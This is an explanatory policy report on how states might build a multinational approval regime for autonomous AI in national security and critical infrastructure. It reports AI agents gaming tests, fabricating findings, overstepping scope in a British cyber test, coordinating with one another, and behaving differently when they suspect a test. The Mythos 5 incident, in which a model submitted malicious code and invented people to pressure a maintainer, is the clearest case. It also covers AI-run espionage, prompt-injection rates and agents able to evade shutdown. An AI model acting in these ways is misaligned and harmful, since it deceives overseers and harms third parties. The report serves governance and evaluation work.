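# Multinational approval of autonomous AI in national security and critical infrastructure: what would need to be decided

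## What a multinational approval regime would be

A multinational approval regime for artificial intelligence would be an arrangement among several states under which certain AI systems could not lawfully go into service until a body designated by those states had authorised them. No such regime exists. The idea matters most in national security and critical infrastructure, where one system's mistake can cross a border in seconds. In national security, it matters above all for operations inside other people's computer networks. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger a society, such as power, water, finance, health care and communications.

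A multinational approval regime would apply to autonomous AI systems, which choose and carry out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Many of the newest consist of a large language model with other software around it. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes how most of these work. The model writes a plan, picks a tool such as a web browser or a database query, uses it, evaluates the result and decides on the next step. It can chain dozens of actions this way with no human input. A system can also be autonomous without a language model, or when people have some part in what it does, such as an officer who sets its goal or an engineer who can stop it.

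The applicant state would apply for approval, either to deploy its own system or on behalf of a company under its jurisdiction that wants to deploy one. An affected state is any state on whose territory or networks the approved system may have effects. It may gain nothing from the deployment and may not know about it.

### Approval and its neighbours

Approval is permission given in advance by a body that has the power to refuse it. Deployment is unlawful until that body gives permission. A body that can only comment on a deployment, or that is told about it afterwards, does not have the power of approval.

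Japan now has an approval body in this sense, but it is purely national. Since 1 October 2026, Japanese police and the Self-Defence Forces have been allowed to enter hostile servers and neutralise them before an attack does damage, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*. An independent commission led by a former high court chief gives the final permission. Authorisation is given case by case, according to TechRadar's *Japan joins list of countries turning towards offensive cyber operations*. The commission applies Japanese law, and the country where the hostile server is located has no vote.

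Under a ban, states cannot apply for permission. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, agreed never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and no office can grant them an exception. A similar ban on highly autonomous hacking systems looks unlikely. *When AI Runs the Operations*, a 2026 Just Security article that draws on a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives three reasons: states have strong strategic incentives to build these systems, attempts at arms control in cyberspace have had little success, and even lethal autonomous weapons are not yet covered by a binding agreement. Anyone who accepts that argument but still wants limits has to consider measures weaker than a ban, and approval is the strongest of them.

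Under a notification rule, a state only has to tell the others what it plans to do. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. The notice helps the other side avoid a false alarm but doesn't give it the right to stop the launch.

Certification is a finding that a product meets a published standard. Aviation authorities issue a type certificate for an aircraft design once the manufacturer has shown that it is airworthy. The certificate covers only the design, so an airline still needs permission to fly the aircraft over a particular country. Similarly, neighbouring countries could have good reason to object to how the owner of a certified AI system plans to use it.

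Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is following agreed rules. The best-known example is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states have not diverted declared nuclear material to weapons. Advocates of international AI oversight often cite this precedent. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, does so in a 2026 opinion article, arguing that the agency works inside nuclear facilities and so gives assurance to countries that could never check for themselves. But national regulators license reactors, not the IAEA, so an AI agency modeled on it could inspect but could not refuse a deployment unless its founders added that power.

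A working regime would probably need several of these instruments together. Approval without verification would rely on the applicant's word, and examiners without a certification standard would have to argue each application from scratch.

### Two cases

Two invented cases show what such a regime would have to handle.

In the cyber case, a state's military runs an AI agent that guards its defence ministry's network. The agent finds an intruder copying files and traces the traffic to four rented servers in an uninvolved third country, where the hosting company does not know its customer's real identity. The agent has general orders allowing pursuit, which an officer gave it some weeks earlier, and no person chooses these servers as targets. It breaks into them, copies what it finds as evidence, deletes the intruder's tools and shuts the machines down, eleven minutes after the first alarm.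 One server also ran a clinic's appointment system, and that system stays offline until the next day. The military's government is the applicant state and the third country is the affected state. Nobody yet knows whether the intruder worked for a government or a criminal gang.

In the grid case, four neighbouring states share one power grid, and a transmission company in one of them wants to put an AI controller in charge of emergency switching. Supply and demand on the grid have to match at every moment. When a large power station fails, the frequency of the current falls in all four states. If it falls far enough, other stations disconnect to prevent damage, and the failure spreads. The controller has two drastic remedies. It can shed load, which means cutting off some customers so that the rest keep their power. It can also open a cross-border link, which disconnects the neighbour because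 an open switch carries no current.

Suppose a power station fails on a winter evening while the company's state is exporting power. The AI controller has a few seconds to choose between blacking out 300,000 homes in its own country and disconnecting the link, which would leave the shortage to the neighbour. Protective relays already make such cuts, but at thresholds that engineers set beforehand and the neighbours can read in a document, whereas the AI controller would weigh the situation and choose.

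The grid case is easier to approve. Everyone knows in advance which three states the controller could hurt, so all three can examine the application, and the company has little reason to hide how the controller works. In the cyber case, the military cannot name the affected state when it applies, because that depends on which country the intruder picks. It also has good reason to keep the agent's methods secret, since an intruder who knew them could evade them or lure the agent into the wrong server. A rule that suits the grid controller may therefore be useless for the military agent.

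### Autonomous operations in 2025 and 2026

Both cases resemble real events. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected an espionage operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It published the details that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The framework divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless individually, and the operators told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

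Claude then carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote the code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. At its peak, it performed several operations a second. People chose the targets and made the decisions at points of escalation: whether to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use the stolen credentials, and which data to take. In one sequence that Anthropic reconstructed, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

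So the attackers had their own approval procedure, and it took minutes. A defender who had to wait for an international committee would face opponents working at that pace.

Anthropic estimated the 80 to 90 percent figure from the pace and volume of requests, and it could see only what passed through its own model. Claude also overstated findings and sometimes made them up, reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

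Others took up the method anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its investigators found the same operating model in every class of actor they examined, from state services to lone individuals. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to monitor whether security products recognised its malware and to rebuild the malware whenever one did. Criminals with suspected links to the ShinyHunters extortion collective dumped more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Intruders at an energy company claimed that they could control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes, which would bring the two invented cases uncomfortably close together. Anthropic picked these cases because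 they were notable, so they do not show how common such operations are, but they do show that the technique no longer requires state backing.

Governments want the same tools. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House pledged to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence and disruption, according to a Just Security article. The article proposes that high-risk offensive operations using the most capable agents should require executive-level authorisation and a written risk assessment, much as covert action does in the United States. Under that proposal, the government that wants to act would approve its own operations.

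### What exists, and what Guterres called for

No international body can authorise or refuse the deployment of an autonomous AI system. According to Accascina, no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work. The decisions that do get made are national. In mid-2026 the US government used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's most capable models for all foreign nationals, which, as Csernatoni and Pawlak note, in effect disabled them for every customer. Two weeks later, according to Accascina, it restored access to the most capable model for roughly a hundred American institutions. These decisions had consequences well beyond the United States, but no other government had a say in them. They also covered only who may have a model, not what a deployed system may do on someone else's network.

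Diplomacy has so far produced voluntary measures. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries signed a statement with no concrete commitment to regulate, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The United States also signed, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

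The most ambitious request since then came on 23 November 2026, at a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told Mark Leon Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that concern had grown after AI models hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Speaking to reporters at the close, he asked states only to "begin discussions", according to FinanzNachrichten's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

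Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists what the framework would contain: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot manage these alone. Most of these are forms of certification and verification, and none is a power to refuse approval. "Oversight" could grow into such a power, or it could mean a published evaluation that a government is free to ignore, and Guterres did not say which. Gill said in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* that the framework is neither a treaty nor a regulation.

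According to the same preview, the summit's discussions would exclude military uses of AI, and therefore the whole cyber case. The grid case would fit better, but only in part. The list singles out advanced models for independent evaluation, and a grid controller may be simple software that is dangerous because of the switches it can operate.

Participation and funding are also undecided. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing and no firm funding in the hosts' closing declaration. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the call at the meetings Gill named as the next steps, starting with a UN dialogue in New York in May 2027.

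Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, came closest to speaking as an affected state. According to Noroeste, she agreed that an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also agreed that her government should have an off switch for the laboratory's models, and wanted this as a condition of sale. A buyer can insist on such a condition, but the third country in the cyber case has bought nothing, so its rights would need a basis other than a sales contract.

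States that wanted to turn the Bridgetown call into an approval regime would have to decide, in roughly this order:

1. Which systems and actions need approval. Every AI controller on a shared grid, or only one that can open a cross-border link?
2. What evidence the applicant state has to supply, and who tests it.
3. Who decides, by what vote, and whether an affected state can block an application.
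4. How a permission that takes weeks to obtain can govern a machine that acts in seconds.
5. What states must declare to inspectors, and how much of the nuclear safeguards system can carry over to software.
6. How inspectors can get an answer out of a military network without learning its secrets.
7. How anyone can tell that the system in service is still the one the body approved.
8. Who investigates after an incident, who can withdraw an approval, and who pays for the clinic's lost day.
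9. Whether a state may keep its national security systems out of the regime altogether.
10. How to proceed when states disagree about how dangerous these systems are.
11. Which of these decisions can go ahead while the others stay open.

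## Which systems and actions would need approval

The founders of an approval regime would have to decide what an applicant state asks permission for (the object of approval) and what makes asking compulsory (the trigger). For example, a treaty could require approval for any agent able to break into foreign computers without specifying whether the state must submit the underlying model, the finished agent or each break-in.

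### Model, system, mission or action

Approval could apply to the AI model itself. The US government acted at this level when it suspended foreign access to Anthropic's most capable models in mid-2026. This option would cost the least to run, because only a few companies train the strongest models and the body might receive only a few dozen applications a year. Each decision would also cover every agent later built on the model. But the examiners would know little about the uses they were permitting, because the same model can tutor a child or attack a chemical company. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in 2025, the dangerous part was the attackers' own framework, which an examination of the model would not have revealed. A grid controller may also contain no large model, in which case model approval would not cover it.

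If approval applied to the deployed system, the applicant would submit the model with its tools, permissions and the place where it runs. Examiners could then see that the controller in the grid case commands a cross-border switch, but they still couldn't see what orders a system would be given. For example, the military agent in the cyber case is the same system whether an officer tells it to guard the ministry's network or to raid a neighbour's.

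Each deployment would need one approval request, plus more for updates. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, also addresses updates, calling on states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon finds and engages targets. If a supplier changes an agent's model every month and each change counts as significant, a hundred agents would need 1,200 requests a year for updates.

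An applicant could instead ask for a class of missions, such as disabling servers that are attacking its defence ministry, for up to an hour, without touching machines that serve the public. The same draft named four ways to limit what a weapon does on its own: the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. Those limits would also work for a cyber agent. Each state might need only a handful of such permissions, and they would cover the orders that a system approval leaves out. The main weakness is that the agent has to judge for itself whether it is still inside the limits. The military agent could have held the permission described above and still shut down the clinic's appointment system, because it didn't know the clinic was there. Applicants would also push for vague classes such as "defending national networks", which would permit almost anything.

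Requiring approval for every action would leave nothing out, but it could produce far too many requests to review. At three actions a second, a pace that the AI in the 2025 espionage campaign could match, one agent would send 10,800 requests an hour. The grid controller might need to cut load only a few times a year, but approvers would have only seconds to decide on each request.

The most workable approach is probably to approve a particular system for a particular class of missions, much as medicines regulators approve a drug for stated conditions. Tests of the underlying model would be part of the evidence, but passing them would not clear the model for every use.

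### Capability as the trigger

Under a capability trigger, approval becomes compulsory once a system can do certain things, whether or not anyone plans to use it that way. The trigger could use the definition of a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA) that security researchers proposed in March 2026. A HACCA can run a cyber operation from start to finish without human supervision. To do so, it must be able to carry out multi-stage attacks on well-defended networks over weeks or longer while avoiding detection. It must also be able to set up its own infrastructure, obtain computing power and money, coordinate copies of itself and evade shutdown.

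The researchers count a system as a HACCA only if it reaches at least the middle level of a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. The scale runs from an amateur with $1,000 and a few days to a leading state's priority operation with up to 1,000 people and $1 billion. The middle level is equivalent to ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to $1 million on one operation. Criminal syndicates work at that level, and it is high enough to threaten a country's critical infrastructure.

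This trigger would cover an agent that has not yet attacked anyone, including one in a laboratory that might escape during a test. But it would miss the military agent in the cyber case, which needs eleven minutes, runs on the ministry's own machines and does not need to be good at evading shutdown. A government could keep any agent below the threshold by having human staff run the infrastructure. The trigger would work better without the operational half of the definition, so that it depended only on what the agent can break into.

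The threshold will also become easier to reach each year. The researchers guessed that HACCAs would become feasible between 2028 and 2030, assuming that the length of software task an AI can complete doubles every seven months. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. A fixed threshold that covers a few state agents at first could cover ordinary commercial products a few years later, which would increase the number of applications for approval.

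### The weapons definition of September 2026

Governments have already agreed on one capability definition, for weapons. An experts' group in Geneva adopted it by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the result as a non-binding text agreed by the convention's 128 states. According to the Greek news site Infocom, the definition covers one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and strike a target with force, without human intervention.

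Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair read out its members' understanding of the wording, in a session that the United Nations transcribed. Under that understanding, the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its intended purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals framed in those terms but did not adopt them. A system falls outside the definition if the people planning the attack have themselves determined the specific group of targets, but it is covered if they name only a category and the machine selects targets within it.

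The military agent in the cyber case is autonomous enough by that test, because its orders named a category, the servers of intruders, and it picked the four machines itself. The words "weapon" and "force" are harder to apply. A chair's draft quoted by the legal scholar Sari (2026) described a combination of weapons and "functionally integrated technological components". A software-only agent would therefore have to be the weapon itself, and governments do not agree that code which deletes files is a weapon or that deleting them is force. An agent that destroyed a power station's turbine in wartime would be much more likely to be covered.

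The text is also hard to apply in peacetime. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), late changes narrowed it from all international law to international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. Most cyber operations, including the one that hits the clinic, take place outside armed conflict.

The grid controller clearly falls outside a definition based on weapons and targets. It contains no weapon, and no one is targeting the neighbour who loses power when the link opens. But people could still die if the heating failed on a winter evening.

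According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), South Korea wanted to narrow the definition by adding a reference to lethal force or causing death. Panama objected that humanitarian law also protects civilians from injury and protects civilian objects. South Korea's wording would have excluded almost every cyber agent from the definition.

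In the same debate, Ireland pointed out that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates, so a machine sent against an approved group of targets can end up attacking something else. This problem is worse for software than for missiles, because a hidden implant in a foreign server may stay inactive for a year. A server that an officer selected in March could be running a clinic's systems by November.

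The Geneva process is unlikely to fill these gaps soon. The convention's review conference in November 2026 continued the work for another two years. Its president, Julien Thoni, said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate and that the states settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. It is unclear whether any binding rules will follow. The September text also no longer mentions design and development, as Human Rights Watch noted, and an approval body would need to examine those stages. The definition is still a useful drafting model because it does not depend on what a system's owner says the system is for.

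### Protected targets

Under a target trigger, approval depends on what the system may act on. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the weapons talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to adopt a rule of this kind, restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day may be a lawful target that day, but it may be carrying ordinary passengers again when the weapon strikes. Rented servers raise the same problem because their customers change from one week to the next, and several can share a machine.

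For cyberspace, the UN has a partial list of what states should leave alone. In 2015 the General Assembly called on states to be guided by eleven voluntary norms of responsible behaviour, and three of these deal with critical infrastructure:

- A state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches its international obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public.
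- It should protect its own critical infrastructure.
- It should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, including requests to curb malicious activity coming from its own territory.

The military agent did not clearly break any of these norms. The harm to the clinic was not intended, and each state decides for itself which infrastructure is critical, so the agent had no common list to check. Under the norms, the ministry could have asked the third country to stop the traffic from the four servers instead of breaking in. To do that within eleven minutes, it would have needed to reach an official who could answer at once and had the power to act.

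The UN Global Mechanism on the security of information and communications technologies (ICT) is now the permanent forum for these norms. It started its substantive work in July 2026, replacing a series of temporary working groups. All member states can take part in its yearly plenary meetings and two thematic groups, and they decide by consensus. They could use it to agree that the norms apply to an AI agent's actions just as they do to an officer's, or to write a common list of protected services. They could also strengthen the existing directory of national contact points, which the ministry would have needed. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) looks at lessons from this kind of diplomacy for talks on military AI. But the mechanism has no inspectors and cannot license or refuse anything, and the consensus rule lets a single government stop it from acquiring such powers.

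A shorter list might be easier to agree on. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai each made proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Sisson argued that in the United States and China, only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems or its strategically important infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. An autonomous system might start such an attack because it malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or fell under someone else's control,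 and the country under attack might have minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered it.

Jiang proposed explicit red lines under which AI would never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and energy, finance and health care would also be protected. He wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments could not use the phrase for different degrees of autonomy. The dialogue's two teams had already run into this problem and decided to write parallel glossaries so that each side could tell what the other meant, according to Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms*.

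His other proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents, on which one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned how useful the existing US-China military crisis line is. Chinese officials did not take American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023, and she expects Beijing might need days to decide how to respond to a crisis.

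These proposals would ban autonomous attacks on the listed targets, but a president could still order an attack without approval from any outside body. The principle of human control has some official backing, since President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has publicly endorsed the new proposals.

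Even a short list has a practical flaw, because some military networks carry both conventional and nuclear traffic, and an agent inside one may not recognise which it has reached. A ban only on knowing attacks would not prevent an agent from attacking nuclear systems by accident.

### Effects across a border

The remaining option is to require approval when a system may change or interrupt something in another country. This matches the reason for having a multinational regime, because a country does not need one to regulate AI that harms only its own people.

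Almost every program on the internet sends data abroad, so the rule should cover only changes and interruptions that the foreign system's owner has not agreed to. It also cannot depend on what the applicant expects, because a ministry that sincerely expected its agent to stay on domestic systems would never apply. Such an expectation can be wrong, as when Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear facilities, spread to computers in several countries it was not aimed at. The Geneva approach would help, with a trigger based on what the system is able to do, given its skills and permissions. An engineer could then avoid the need for approval by blocking the agent's outgoing connections.

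In the grid case, it would make more sense to require approval for controllers that handle more than a set number of megawatts than only for those that can open a cross-border link. The second rule would be too narrow because all four states share one frequency, so a controller that cuts too little load in one state lowers the frequency in the others too. Grid operators already plan for a sudden loss of a given size (3,000 megawatts in continental Europe), and a controller that handles only a small fraction of that amount could be exempt.

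The table applies the three triggers to eight examples. Capability here means the full HACCA definition, and a target counts if it is nuclear command or critical infrastructure in any country.

| Example | Capability | Target | Cross-border effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent patches its own ministry's office computers | No | No | No |
| An agent cuts an infected hospital network off from the internet, at home | No | Yes | No |
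| The military agent shuts down four rented servers abroad | No, because its ministry runs the infrastructure | Not as far as the agent knows | Yes |
| An agent plants dormant access in a foreign power company's network | Probably, if it stays hidden for months unaided | Yes | Only if a break-in counts as an effect |
| The grid controller sheds load at home | No | Yes | Yes, through the shared frequency |
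| The grid controller opens a cross-border link | No | Yes | Yes |
| A security company's agent attacks a bank's network at the bank's request | Possibly | Yes | No, if it stays inside the bank's systems |
| A HACCA runs in a laboratory's sealed test network | Yes | No | Only if it escapes |

Only the effect trigger clearly covers both invented cases. The target trigger would require multinational approval for many domestic matters, such as the hospital's network, that other countries have no reason to vote on.

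Dormant access, which militaries call pre-positioned access, is the hardest case. It should count as an effect, because a state that already has a way in can black out a city before any committee could meet. But no government would apply for approval to plant access in a rival's power grid. An outright prohibition, like the one Jiang suggested for autonomous attacks on nuclear command, fits this case better than an approval procedure.

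### Defence and offence use the same tools

The same AI agent can find weaknesses for a defender to repair or for an attacker to exploit. Companies such as XBOW and RunSybil sell AI agents that attack a customer's network to find its weaknesses before criminals do. Criminals and state groups have for years abused Cobalt Strike, a commercial program made for such tests. If nobody can tell a defensive agent from an offensive one by examining it, critics can argue that an approval body would either approve both or obstruct both.

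A strong argument against requiring approval based on capability alone is that the burden would fall most heavily on defenders, because criminals would not apply. Regional utilities and hospitals already struggle to keep up with ordinary security practice, and a long wait for permission to use a better tool would leave them exposed for longer.

The argument is much weaker against a trigger based on effects, because examiners would not have to classify the tool, only ask whose systems it can enter and whether the owners have agreed. The bank has agreed to the security company's attack, and the ministry needs nobody's permission to patch its own computers. The third country in the cyber case never agreed, and the military's defensive purpose does not change the effect on the clinic.

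The effect trigger cannot keep an agent in its approved role. An agent permitted to test one bank needs only a new address and a new instruction to attack another. Tying approval to a class of missions would make that unlawful, but the body would still need a way to detect violations.

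## What evidence an applicant would have to supply

Suppose the founders decide to approve each system for a stated class of missions. An application would have to describe the system, define its intended use, report test results, set out its limits, explain how people can stop it and say which later changes would void the approval. The closest published model is a list of eight safeguards in Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, from August 2026. The article responds to a US presidential memorandum that sets up a programme for private companies to run cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under federal control. If those companies use AI agents, the article wants the government to require:

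1. testing on cyber ranges, which are secure simulations of real computer networks
2. certification by senior officials that the system is fit for the job, and by political leaders that using it is appropriate
3. real-time monitoring
4. built-in ways for operators to intervene or shut the system down
5. tamper-proof logs
6. a narrower set of targets
7. stronger penalties for companies that break their contracts or act recklessly
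8. stricter reporting when an operation exceeds its limits

Penalties and reporting matter after something has gone wrong, but the other six could go straight into an application.

### The system and its intended use

The description would cover the exact version of the model, the tools and accounts it can use, the machines it runs on and its safety filters, which are easy to overlook. Companies usually release their strongest models with filters that block dangerous hacking, and a military that wants its agent to break into servers would have to switch them off. The developer's test results for the filtered product would then be for a different system from the one in the application.

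The applicant would have to define the intended use precisely enough to test. For the grid controller, the definition could set a maximum number of megawatts to cut and a frequency below which the controller may open the link. The military agent's use is harder to define because the agent has to judge for itself which servers are off limits. The applicant should explain how the agent finds out who relies on a server and what it does when it can't tell. An agent that attacks servers it can't identify would hit the clinic, but if it leaves them alone, intruders could easily evade it by making any server look ambiguous.

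### What clean tests can prove

If a system fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 runs without a failure, an examiner can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A system that failed more often would have had less than a 5 percent chance of completing those runs without a failure.

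That can still leave a lot of failures if the system is busy:

| Clean runs | Failure rate they support | Average failures that rate allows at 10,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Below 3 in 100 | Up to 300 a day |
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Up to 10 a day |
| 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Up to 1 a day |
| 3,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Up to 1 every 100 days |

A grid controller that acts in five emergencies a year would fail much less often. If it failed in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies, it would average less than one failure in 200 years. States may disagree about how many failures they can accept, but they can agree on this calculation.

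The testing time is manageable up to a point. If each run lasts eleven minutes, like the operation in the cyber case, 3,000 runs would occupy one cyber range for 23 days. Three million would take about 63 years, or about half a year on 120 ranges at once. If there is a single failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the applicant would need about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000 to support the same claim.

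An applicant could cheat by repeating the test until the system passed. A system that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 5 percent chance of passing each test, so after fourteen attempts it would more likely than not have passed at least once. The approval body should therefore make applicants register each test before they run it and report every outcome.

Current agents are far from 1 in 1,000. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched a public tracker that measures, among other things, how often agents cheat by exploiting a loophole to pass a task without doing it. The best result was 0.8 percent, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs. Even at a rate of 0.8 percent, 100 independent runs have about a 55 percent chance of including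 at least one case of cheating (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰).

The 0.8 percent is an average across 25 scenarios, so an agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would get the same score. Examiners would need the rate for each scenario, especially those that resemble the mission, and details of how bad each failure was. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has warned that more capable models could do more harm by cheating even if they cheat no more often, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

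Any such rate also depends on how well the testers spot failures. In its study of cheating, AISI used an AI monitor to review the agents' reasoning and actions. It treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases. NIST, the US standards institute, found agents solving test problems with information they were not supposed to have, which makes an agent look more competent than it is.

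### Opponents and unfamiliar networks

The rule of three assumes that the test runs are independent and that they resemble what the system will encounter in service. Tests of a grid controller roughly satisfy both conditions, because power stations fail for reasons unrelated to the controller and engineers can simulate the physics well.

A failure rate measured in random tests does not hold when an intruder chooses the servers and what the agent finds on them. He can look for the one situation that the testers left out, and once he finds it, he can use it every time and against every other agent that runs on the same model. A failure that turned up once in 10,000 random tests could then happen in most of the operations that matter.

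Gray Swan also tests agents against attackers who hide malicious instructions in the material the agents read. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attempts, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Attackers succeeded 94.3 percent of the time against the worst model, from Nvidia. These figures are more useful for the cyber case than the cheating rates because someone was trying to make the agent fail. But a real intruder can make more than 15 attempts, and can practise on his own copy if the model is publicly available.

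Test conditions can mislead even without an opponent. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) points out that many defensive agents learn by trial and error in simulated networks and struggle when the real network has an unfamiliar layout. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers who keep adjusting a weapon system until it does well at one test site can make it worse elsewhere, including in conditions that were part of its original training. The approval body would need to keep some test scenarios secret from applicants and replace them regularly.

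### The British cyber test of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI asked seven models to find protected data inside a simulated network. It gave them internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters to see the models' full abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* records that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model that had 43 runs in all. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

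Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or specifically told it not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led it to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, but it also exceeded its scope when the instructions were correct. An examiner would learn more from these runs than from any description in an application.

The clean runs are much weaker evidence. Five of the seven models had no incidents in their combined 44 runs, but by the rule of three, a pooled failure rate of almost 7 percent could still produce that record. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

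AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the agent continue in a simulation, and it kept attacking in every sample. Yet when the researchers gave it enough of the added information and asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, so an examiner who only interviewed the model would have been wrongly reassured.

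The researchers also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, compared with 32 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 0.3 percent for the newer Mythos 5.1 and none for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83 percent of Anthropic's own replays from one point in the original incident. So the same model misbehaved in 21, 60 or 83 percent of runs, depending on the set-up and on what the testers counted. A failure rate in an application means little unless the applicant also describes how it was measured.

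The fall from 60 to 0.3 percent may overstate the improvement in behaviour. Mythos 5 considered in only 2 percent of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers and users intend. The newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models were better behaved or just better at recognising the test.

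Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse than it otherwise would. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt. Its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with Gray Swan's best score, shows more signs of recognising tests, according to an OpenAI document that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

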